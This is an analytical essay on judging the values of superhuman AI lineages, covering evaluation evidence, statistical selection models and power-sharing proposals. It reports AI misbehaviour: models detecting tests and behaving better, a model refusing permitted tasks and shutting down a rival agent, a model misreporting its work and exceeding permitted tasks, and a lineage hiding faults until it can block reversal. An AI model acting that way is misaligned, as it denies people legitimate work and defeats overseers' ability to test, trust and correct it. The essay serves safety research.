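| Published specification | What the developer wants | Training may not produce it |
| Answers to moral questions | What the system says it values | The system may have learnt what people like to hear |
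| Conduct in tests | What it does in situations that someone thought to set up | It may recognise the test |
| Conduct in use | What it does when the consequences are real | Serious failures may be rare or go unnoticed |
| The model's internals | How it reaches its decisions | People may misread what they find |

### Promises and behaviour

Developers' constitutions are the easiest evidence to get. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow them. An AI model wrote prompts to test each rule in a developer's document. The developer's own model answered the prompts and then judged whether its answers had followed the rule. By this measure Anthropic scored 82 per cent, OpenAI 76 per cent and Google 64 per cent. These figures do not show how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers picked prompts that would draw out both good and bad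 answers. Google's rules also came from a 2022 document about an earlier system, and all the models are now old.

A model can be right to break a rule. OpenAI's document told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Some models explained how to perform CPR, which could save a life, and the AI judges marked this as a violation. A lineage that always obeyed its constitution might therefore have worse values than one that sometimes disobeyed.

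The judge could instead put thousands of moral questions to the model. But a model that has learnt from human writing about ethics can work out how a good person would answer, even if it would act differently. The answers can also depend on how the judge asks. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warns that results can change when a question is multiple-choice rather than open-ended, and that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

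A system's actions are better evidence of its values than its statements, but tests of those actions can support different conclusions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's evaluations indicated GPT-6 Astra was more likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect safety restrictions. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These findings can both be correct because the tests covered different situations, but someone who saw only one would misjudge how the lineage was changing.

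A single model's values can be just as hard to summarize. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. In other tests, it refused tasks it had permission to do because it thought they might cause harm. Whether someone called the model ruthless or scrupulous might depend on which of these behaviors they saw.

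### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose the judge gives a lineage 300 independent chances to deceive someone and it takes none of them. If it deceived people 1 per cent of the time, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The judge can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the lineage deceives people less than about 1 per cent of the time.

More generally, *n* trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 ÷ *n*. The judge would need about three million such trials to bring that limit down to one in a million. That precision could matter, because a system that made ten million decisions a day and failed in just under 1 per cent of them would have nearly 100,000 failures daily.

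The limit applies only to situations like the ones in the trials. Suppose one decision in a thousand gives the lineage an opportunity to gain power unnoticed, and it always takes it. If the judge examined 300 decisions at random, there would be a 74 per cent chance that none of them included such an opportunity. The judge could set up such situations deliberately, but a superhuman lineage might see opportunities that no person had thought of testing.

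Records of what a system has already done are much more plentiful, but people can miss important cases when they search them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It had overlooked some transcripts, and found a fourth case in August while preparing material for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

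Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this doesn't measure how often Claude breaks into something when it has the chance, because most of the transcripts presumably gave it none. The incidents are also ambiguous evidence about Claude's values. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A system that attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional may be careless rather than malicious.

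### When the system recognises the test

A system can also behave better than it otherwise would when it believes it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and Anthropic thinks it may occur more often than anyone can currently detect.

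If a lineage behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, even 300 trials without a failure may give the judge almost no evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

| Tests the lineage recognised | Tests it did not recognise | Failure rates the judge can rule out with 95% confidence | Chance of a clean record if it fails 5% of the time when unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | Above 1% | About 1 in 5 million |
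| 270 | 30 | Above 9.5% | 21% |
| 297 | 3 | Above 63% | 86% |

The judge sees the same record in all three cases and may not know which one applies. More trials of the same kind would help little, because the lineage would recognise most of them as tests too. Making the tests more realistic would help, but a more capable lineage will probably be better at noticing what is still artificial about them.

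METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment (how well its goals fit what people intend). Several weeks of public use without a major incident somewhat reassured METR. A model is less likely to mistake public use for a test, but public use rarely gives it the chance to do something catastrophic, so a judge learns little from it about what the model would do with such a chance.

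The judge might try to examine what produces the AI's behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI can read it for signs of deceit. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers, so they do not rely on what the model writes. To learn what a pattern in those numbers means, they need cases in which they already know what the model is doing. They can create such cases for lies about facts by asking questions the model can answer correctly. Doing the same for a moral outlook would be harder, especially if a superhuman lineage cared about something people had no concept of.

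### METR's opinion of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases an overall risk assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and a then-unreleased model on imperfect evidence of this kind. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the company's previous rating. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed.

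Anthropic supports this with four arguments, and presents each on its own as showing only that such misalignment is unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Together they can justify more confidence than any one alone, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If Claude models had learnt to recognise tests, for example, both the new test results and the good record of earlier models would presumably be weaker evidence.

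*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

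If today's models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, that reassurance will disappear as they improve. People judging superhuman lineages will then have to rely on evidence about the systems' values, and METR already finds that evidence inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

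More independent auditors would still need a better method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of audits is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she notes that training may have taught the models only to do well on them. An auditor could confirm a lineage's score without knowing how well the score reflects its values.

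### OpenAI rejects a successor

People have nevertheless rejected a new generation of a lineage because of how it behaved. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

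*OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, from NDTV Profit, reports that the model had also improved in some ways, including being less likely to give up when a task became hard. The two changes may be connected, since a system that persists past obstacles may also persist past restrictions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off and said the model had not quite met the company's standard. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

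OpenAI had several advantages that a judge of superhuman lineages might lack. Its testers could compare the model's account of its work with a record of what it had done. They also had an earlier model for comparison, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the new one did worse in two safety evaluations. Their standard did not depend on settling any dispute in moral philosophy, because totalists and critical-level theorists can agree that an assistant should not misreport its work. And the company could still reject the model, because the public had not begun to rely on it.

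The decision is good evidence that people can reject a lineage's next generation for faults they can see, but much weaker evidence that they would catch hidden faults, because a model that hid its faults well enough would have passed.

### Does the verdict cover the next generation?

Giving a lineage more influence also gives influence to generations that do not exist yet. Developers already try to extend their assessments to future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic applied its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a stated scope. This is sensible if the scope excludes models that are much more capable or were trained very differently. But Anthropic now lists among the limits of its risk assessment that models could change suddenly with scale.

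Even a perfect record leaves considerable doubt about a lineage's distant descendants. Suppose eight generations have behaved well and the judge knows nothing else about the lineage. Under the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the ninth will also behave well is (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90 per cent. The chance that all of the next five will do so is 9 ÷ 14, or 64 per cent.

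The rule may still be too generous, because it treats every generation as the product of the same process. Developers change their training methods, and GPT-6.1 Astra became more deceptive in what was, judging by its version number, a minor update. A lineage may also have behaved well for eight generations only because it could not yet gain anything by behaving badly. The ninth might be the first that could deceive its testers, in which case the earlier ones would be poor evidence about it.

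Verdicts on an AI system's values also go out of date faster as development speeds up. According to Mother Jones, a METR report of November 2026 concluded that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company to reach that conclusion. A study of GPT-6 Astra's values that took as long and began in early September would have ended after GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

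A lineage that promises to pass on its values might be unable to do so. If its developers do not know how to give a model exactly the values they intend, the lineage may not know either, at least until it is much better than they are at training models. A judge would then need evidence about the lineage's skill at training successors as well as about its values.

### The case for handing over

In the June 2026 essay on handing decisions to morally reflective AIs, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs' values to change. A judge who followed this advice would have to approve a way of changing values, not just a set of values.

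The essay gives three main reasons for handing control to AIs. They could be more virtuous than people, because developers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. They could also be much more intelligent, and could keep up when technology changes too fast for human decisions. Bentham's Bulldog adds that every past society made terrible moral errors, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. For instance, people might neglect huge numbers of digital minds even if AI advisers told them not to.

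The essay compares three futures: an optimal world, where the right values guide everything; a compromise world, where reasonable moral views share control; and an unguided world, where no moral aim directs how people and AIs use resources. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of a compromise one. Good reflective AIs would probably bring about an optimal world if there are moral truths and a compromise world if there aren't. People left in charge would probably end up with an unguided world.

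If an optimal world were worth 100, an unguided one would be worth less than 1. If failure were worth 0, handing over control would be the better bet even with only a 1 per cent chance of an optimal world. But a powerful lineage with bad values could create a future worth much less than 0. If failure were worth −100, the chance of success would have to be above 50 per cent. The case for handing over control therefore depends heavily on whether people can tell which AIs to trust.

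Bentham's Bulldog doubts that a human veto would help, and compares it to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would make his play worse. But people know from Carlsen's wins that he is better than a beginner, and they know that he is trying to win. They could be unsure whether a moral adviser has better judgment than they do, and whether it is trying to advise them well. A veto would protect them if the adviser turned out to have other aims.

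### What the six preconditions ask of people

People would have to decide whether an AI had met each of the essay's six preconditions.

The first question is whether the AI is aligned. Evidence that it is not scheming could come from consistently friendly behaviour when it could misbehave in important situations, or from interpretability research that reveals its motives. People could rely on the behaviour only if they knew whether the AI believed the opportunities to misbehave were real, and on the research only if they knew they had read the motives correctly. The essay is optimistic that people will be able to tell soon after advanced AI arrives, and jokes that in 500 years they will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. Survival would rule out a lineage that wanted to kill everyone, but not one that was quietly making the future much worse than it could have been.

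An AI with philosophical aptitude wants to find moral truths, changes its mind when it meets new evidence and sometimes holds views that people do not. The last trait is the hardest to assess, because people would have to judge whether an unfamiliar view is true or mistaken. Surveys of philosophers could show that an AI argues well, but not that its conclusions are right. The high ratings people give AI moral advice have the same limit. Bentham's Bulldog says that once people are sure of an AI's aptitude, they should ask it whether the values it endorses are objectively good. But if they had misjudged its aptitude, they would have no separate way to check its answer.

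The AI must also be unwilling to lock in its values, unless it has a strong reason to think they are correct. People could give it new arguments and see whether it changed its mind. The exception would be harder to judge, because a totalist lineage certain of the total view would think it had such a reason. Bentham's Bulldog suggests making an early handover reversible through a legal process, which would let people correct a mistake if the AI still respected the process once it was in charge.

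Coherence means having fairly stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that current AIs do not have them. People can measure stability by asking a model the same question many times. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses similar work by Anthropic researchers, who found that models' errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. This suggests that a model that answers easy moral questions consistently may not do so for hard ones.

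Kinne objects that consistent answers can still fail to match reality, and that the method needs tasks with known targets. A lineage could also be perfectly consistent about a terrible goal. When its preferences changed, people would have to decide whether the reason was good, which is often the question they wanted its help with. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt that current AI agents have a real capacity for a sense of justice or a conception of a good life. They expect developers would have to build these capacities deliberately, and call for research into how close AI systems are to having them.

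Intelligence is probably the easiest precondition for people to check. They can see whether a lineage proves theorems, predicts events and runs projects better than experts do. But a lineage could do all of this with almost any values, so these successes would show only that it could act effectively on whatever values it had.

Finally, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to have already made good decisions when less was at stake, for example by running a company. People would then make the major decisions for a period, mostly in consultation with AI. People could see whether the company made money, kept its contracts and obeyed the law, but they would have to use their own moral views to decide whether it had treated everyone as it should. They would also have to infer how the AI would act with far more power, and a lineage that wanted such power would have a strong reason to run the company well.

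## How good must the judge be, and must anyone pick a winner?

Anyone who chooses between superhuman lineages will make mistakes. A simple statistical model can show how accurate a judge must be to do usefully better than drawing lots. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a lineage's true value, and people who disagree about what makes a value system better will disagree about what the model measures.

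### Choosing the top score

Suppose each of N lineages has a true value, and the judge gives each one a score. Both follow a bell curve, with correlation *r* between them. If *r* is 1, the scores match the true values perfectly, and if it is 0, the scores are useless. The unit of value is the spread (standard deviation) among lineages, so a lineage one spread above average is better than about 84 per cent of them.

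If the judge picks the lineage with the highest score, its expected advantage over one picked at random is

*r* × spread in true value × *m*,

where *m* is the average size of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. The methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put *m* at 0.56 for two lineages, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Animal breeders use a formula of the same form. *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions and Response to Selection for Milk Production Traits* predicts how much a flock of sheep will improve by multiplying how selective the breeder is, how accurately the breeder can assess the rams, and how much the rams differ genetically. If any of the three is zero, the flock does not improve.

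Experiments usually report how often a judge picks the right one of two answers, which has to be converted into *r*. For two lineages picked at random, the judge prefers the better one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π.

This follows from a relation Greiner published in 1909, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) uses to convert between two measures of correlation. In the experiment with 507 human judges, 57.6 per cent of those who read a debate then chose the right statement, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24. The questions were factual, so this figure may be too high for a dispute about values.

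| How often the judge is right about a pair | *r* | Gain when choosing from 2 | From 10 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 57.6% | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.46 | 1.24 | 2.03 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

A judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time gains about 0.36 spreads by choosing among ten lineages. A lineage that far above average is better than about 64 per cent of the others. That gain is worth having if the stakes are high, but this judge would pick a worse-than-average lineage more than a third of the time.

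Such a judge would gain more from better judgement than from more lineages. With ten lineages and 57.6 per cent accuracy, the gain is 0.36. Increasing the number of lineages to a hundred raises it to 0.59, while keeping the same ten and improving accuracy to 70 per cent raises it to 0.90. But having more lineages still helps a judge with some skill. Someone who is right about 62 per cent of the time and chooses among ten lineages does as well, on average, as a perfect judge choosing between two.

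A judge who ranks 58 per cent of pairs correctly will give the top score to the best of ten lineages only 18 per cent of the time, according to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For an even chance, *r* would have to be about 0.78, which means judging about 79 per cent of pairs correctly. Missing the best may not matter much, according to the same page, since the second-best of a hundred lineages may be nearly as good.

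### A winner looks better than it is

A lineage can come top because it is good or because the judge overrated it, and the judge has usually overrated the winner to some degree. In the model, the winner of ten lineages scores 1.54 spreads above average. If *r* is 0.24, its true value is 0.36 spreads above average, so about three-quarters of its apparent lead is error.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in AI systems that improve themselves. A language model rewrote its own instructions four ways, tried each version on a small set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current one. The researchers also tested the versions on hundreds of other questions to see how good they really were. When the model chose using 16 questions, the winner's true lead over the average version was 1 to 51 per cent of its lead on those questions,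 depending on the model and task.

These errors built up as the system reused the same questions. By the end, its score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the bias on average, though a single estimate of the improvement was still off by about 6 points.

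A judge of lineages could likewise reserve some tests and some human assessors for checking the winner. This would expose a lead that came from luck, but not a prejudice that these assessors shared with the ones used in the selection.

### When persuasiveness counts

So far, the judge's errors have not favoured any kind of lineage. Suppose instead that the score is the lineage's true value plus *w* times its persuasiveness, with both measured in standard units. If the correlation between value and persuasiveness is *c*, then

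*r* = (1 + *wc*) ÷ √(1 + *w*² + 2*wc*).

The judge does worse than chance when *wc* is below −1. If persuasiveness counts twice as much as value (*w* = 2), this happens when the correlation *c* is below −0.5.

| Correlation between value and persuasiveness | *r* | Gain when choosing from 10 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| −0.3 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
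| −0.6 | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| −0.8 | −0.45 | −0.69 | −1.12 |

At a correlation of −0.6, the judge would do better to choose at random, and having more lineages to choose from makes the result worse because they are more likely to include a bad one with exceptional charm. Plant breeders face a similar problem. *In pursuit of a better world*, a paper on crop improvement, explains that when two traits have a negative genetic correlation, improving one worsens the other, and breeders cannot always break the link.

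Nobody knows what the correlation would be for AI lineages. It could be positive if wiser lineages had better arguments, or negative if good lineages refused to manipulate people. It could also be negative if developers made lineages more persuasive but less accurate, as happened in the experiments on political persuasion. The judge has more control over *w*, the weight on persuasiveness. At a correlation of −0.6, halving *w* from 2 to 1 would raise *r* from −0.12 to 0.45. Limits on speed and length might therefore help the judge more than a better understanding of ethics would.

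### Rejecting only the worst

The bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. In reality they may be more common, especially if a few lineages can charm almost anyone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. If a reward model's errors were simple bell-curve noise, answers with higher scores should always be better on average. In the experiments, harder optimisation for the score eventually stopped helping, so the errors can't have been simple bell-curve noise.

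Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the strength of this effect depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. The effect is weak if the errors follow a bell curve, but if huge errors are common enough, a higher score among the top candidates can mean a lower true value. The effect is strongest when the worst candidates also have the most extreme errors, as they would if the most dangerous lineages were also the most manipulative.

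Suppose one lineage in a hundred has a true value of −5 but can charm the judge into giving it the top score. The rest are ordinary, and the judge's *r* for them is 0.24.

| What the judge does | Chance of getting a charmer | Expected value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the top scorer of 2 | 2% | 0.03 |
| Picks the top scorer of 10 | 10% | −0.15 |
| Picks the top scorer of 100 | 63% | −2.95 |
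| Rejects the lower half of 100, then draws lots | 2% | about 0.09 |

Drawing lots among the better half discards some of the judge's information, but a lineage that charms the judge gains nothing by ranking first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a similar rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping less than about the top half of the candidates can be counterproductive. Safely picking out the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule is rough, and a judge with an *r* of 0.24 falls far outside the range where it gives useful advice, but it favours rejecting bad lineages over trying to pick the best.

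Vetoes also require less moral agreement, because almost everyone would reject a lineage that lies and injures people. But the totalist and critical-level lineages could both avoid a veto, and someone would still have to choose between worlds A and B.

The main objection to a veto is that it catches only faults the judge can see. Suppose 10 of 100 lineages are dangerous and the judge can recognise half of these. After the veto, 5 of the remaining 95 are dangerous. If their successors inherit the ability to pass inspection, repeating the veto removes none of them, and over time the dangerous lineages may become a larger share of the total. A veto can also wrongly remove a lineage that alarms the judge only because it has seen through a common human prejudice.

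### Small steps that people can take back

People can also limit the damage by giving a lineage influence gradually and withdrawing it if things go badly. The judge then learns from the results and can correct early mistakes. Each decision matters less, so people need less confidence to make it.

Small changes are harder to assess, though. To detect an effect half as large with the same confidence, a judge needs about four times as many independent tests. Hu and Tang describe an extreme case in which every proposed change is slightly and equally harmful. A judge who tests each one on fresh questions and adopts whatever seems better will sometimes adopt one by mistake. The system slowly gets worse, while each adopted change looks like an improvement. Earlier work had reported such a decline in real systems. Hu and Tang saw it in their exploratory runs but not in the larger study they had planned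 in advance.

The remedy in theory is to demand a clear lead before changing anything. If proposals are on average worse than the present arrangement by *d*, their true effects have a spread of *s* and the judge's errors have a spread of *e*, the required lead is

*d* × *e*² ÷ *s*².

When *d* and *s* are 1 and *e* is 2, the judge should accept a proposal only if it looks more than 4 units better. In practice, the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried did no better over whole runs than accepting whatever scored higher. A judge of lineages would also have to guess *d*, since nobody knows whether giving a superhuman lineage more influence usually makes things better or worse.

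More seriously, the steps can add up to a change people cannot undo. If a lineage starts with 1 per cent of the influence and its share grows by a tenth at each review, it will have more than half after 42 reviews. It could probably block a reversal long before then, because people would have come to depend on it. A lineage that understood the plan would have a strong incentive to behave well until it could block a reversal.

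### Waiting before choosing

If judging well is hard, people could put off the choice. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be. Ord has suggested it might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has said perhaps a million years. In a description quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, people would finish reflecting before making any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars.

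Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose can still see that a good education keeps options open. The essay's provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments win over time.

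Forethought distinguishes this from designing a utopia, which earlier generations did badly despite their confidence. It also rejects solving only the most urgent problem at the time, because superintelligence will bring many problems at once, and people will need a way to decide between curing diseases sooner and slowing down to become wiser. By the same reasoning, a judge of lineages would establish the conditions for a good decision before choosing a lineage.

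Waiting would raise the judge's *r* only if reflection improved people's judgement. Anna and Ben, who heard the same arguments in different orders, could reflect for a century and still disagree. People might also need new experiences to find out that they are wrong, and they would have fewer new experiences if their society froze its development while they reflected.

Making everyone wait would also take great power. A single lineage that began to spread through space while the others were reflecting might settle the matter on its own. Someone would need the power to stop it for centuries, without using that power to impose their own values. Whoever could do so would already hold the position that the judge was supposed to award. Hanson, who would rather people did not choose between lineages at all, titled a 2021 blog post *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

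Keeping options open also carries risk, because the options include terrible futures and every extra year gives someone another chance to bring one about.

### Sharing the future

People could avoid naming a winner by letting several lineages keep some influence and trade with one another. In April 2026, Forethought published simple models of how many powerholders would be best. The models concern powerful people rather than AI lineages, but some of the reasoning also applies to lineages.

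One model divides powerholders into three kinds. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to realise them. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" care mainly about what happens nearby and leave distant galaxies to others. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the share of the possible value that the world achieves is

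B ÷ (R + B).

With few powerholders, there will probably be no bodhisattva among them, so each extra person is another chance to get one. Once there are plenty of bodhisattvas and rivals, the expected share levels off at *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are their respective proportions among powerholders. Adding more people then makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average.

Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom could reduce the value of everything to zero. Suppose one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 a rival, and one in 100,000 a destroyer.

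| Number of powerholders | Expected share of value without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0 |

Forethought uses a range of guesses about these proportions to estimate that the best number is between about 10,000 and a million. Only the lower figure accounts for destroyers. The estimate is very sensitive to the guesses, which put bodhisattvas at anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. It also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, which is one reason Forethought thinks the true optimum is probably higher.

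Ten AI lineages would fall far short of that number. The model assumes that powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random from everyone alive, but lineages trained on much the same texts may differ less. On the other hand, developers can try to build a bodhisattva, so a good value system might be much more common among lineages than among people. The model offers no way to estimate how often they would succeed.

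Trade could help even when most lineages are rivals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people value for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but would not pay for alone because they care more about their own projects. Suppose each lineage values a unit spent on such a good at *m* times a unit spent on its own project. If N lineages each contribute one unit, each gives up one unit of value and gets N × *m*, so they all gain if N is greater than 1 ÷ *m*. A hundred lineages could therefore agree to fund a good if *m* were just over 1 per cent, while five would need *m* to be more than 20 per cent.

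Trade works much less well when one side regards the other's project as a catastrophe. Suppose the totalist and critical-level lineages split the world's resources equally. The totalist uses its half to create 50 million people at a welfare of 5, and its rival creates half a million at 90. The result is worth 295 million on the total view but −210 million on the critical-level view, so the critical-level lineage would prefer that neither population were created. It would give up a great deal to stop the totalist, but the totalist would refuse, because even a world that was entirely A would be worth only 90 million to it.

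A third option might make the bargain work. If the same resources could support 30 million people at a welfare of 12, the total view would value that world at 360 million and the critical-level view at 60 million. Both lineages would prefer it to dividing the resources. Whether such a world is possible is a question of fact, and the lineages would have good reason to look for it together.

A judge could encourage this kind of bargaining without dividing anything. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so a majority cannot simply ignore a minority. If the total view had 55 per cent of the seats and the delegates failed to agree, B would have a 55 per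 cent chance of winning. The expected value of that lottery is about 316 million on the total view and −239 million on the critical-level view, so both groups would again do better by agreeing on 30 million people at a welfare of 12.

Newberry and Ord use a different example to show how following one's favourite theory can go wrong. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, has only 9 per cent confidence in each. If the other 10 per cent goes to egoism, they would follow egoism. The parliament avoids this because the ten versions together still hold 90 per cent of the seats. But this works only if seats are proportional to credence. If every lineage got the same number of seats, a developer could gain votes by releasing ten slightly different versions of one model. Someone would therefore have to decide how much credence each lineage deserved,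 which is much the same judgement that sharing power was supposed to avoid.

### Leaving the choice to competition

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems. One reason for hope is that human values also arose under fierce competition. Groups that cooperated beat groups that did not, so people came to feel affection for their friends and anger at cheats. Cultures then turned these feelings into ideals such as honour, charity and justice. Competition also does not always leave one winner. Many species of plankton coexist while competing for the same light and nutrients, partly because when one species becomes very common, others benefit from specialising against it.

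On this view, competing AIs could develop values that people would recognise, but only under certain conditions.

| Condition | Why it encourages recognisable values | How it might fail among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The rest can unite against a bully | One AI becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides profit from trade | AIs with single, opposed goals have little to exchange |
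| A need to prevent cheating | Honesty and loyalty help to keep it in check | AIs that can read each other's internals may not need them |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs that merge or split may have no lasting identity |
| Good communication | Agents can make agreements | Probably a smaller problem for AIs than for people |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | An AI may work out each time whether stealing pays |

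A simple example shows how reputation can encourage cooperation. Suppose two agents get 3 points each when both cooperate and 1 point each when both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5. If the victim never cooperates again, the cheater gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of each further round is below one half. AIs that expected to deal with each other for centuries would therefore have a strong incentive to cooperate.

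That incentive protects only those with something to offer. In the same game, an agent that gained nothing from people's cooperation would lose nothing by cheating them. The lineages could become honest and even generous with one another while taking the land and energy that people need. Values that people recognise may also be bad, since competition among humans produced conquest and slavery as well as friendship.

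Competition may also reward lineages that care little about what their successors value. A lineage that wants to preserve its values has to check each new generation carefully, while a less careful rival can experiment freely and grow faster. The values people liked at the start might therefore fade, even if no lineage set out to abandon them. People could try to maintain the conditions in the table, for example by stopping any lineage from becoming stronger than all the rest. They would then not need to pick the best value system, but they would need accurate information about each lineage's power and enough power of their own to intervene.

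### Who could enforce a verdict?

All these proposals except pure competition need someone who can act on a decision, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Judges of superhuman lineages may lack that kind of control.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI staging a coup. Economies and governments have served human interests partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of the work, people lose the leverage that came from being needed, even if they keep the right to vote. These losses can reinforce each other, as when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the law.

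If that is right, people could end up unable to replace a lineage even if it obeyed them at every step. A government that tried might find that its hospitals, banks and army all ran on the lineage, and that a rival country was gaining ground in the meantime. Well-behaved AIs might warn people about this and help them keep control. That would help if people listened and could act together, but each company or country might fear falling behind if it acted alone.

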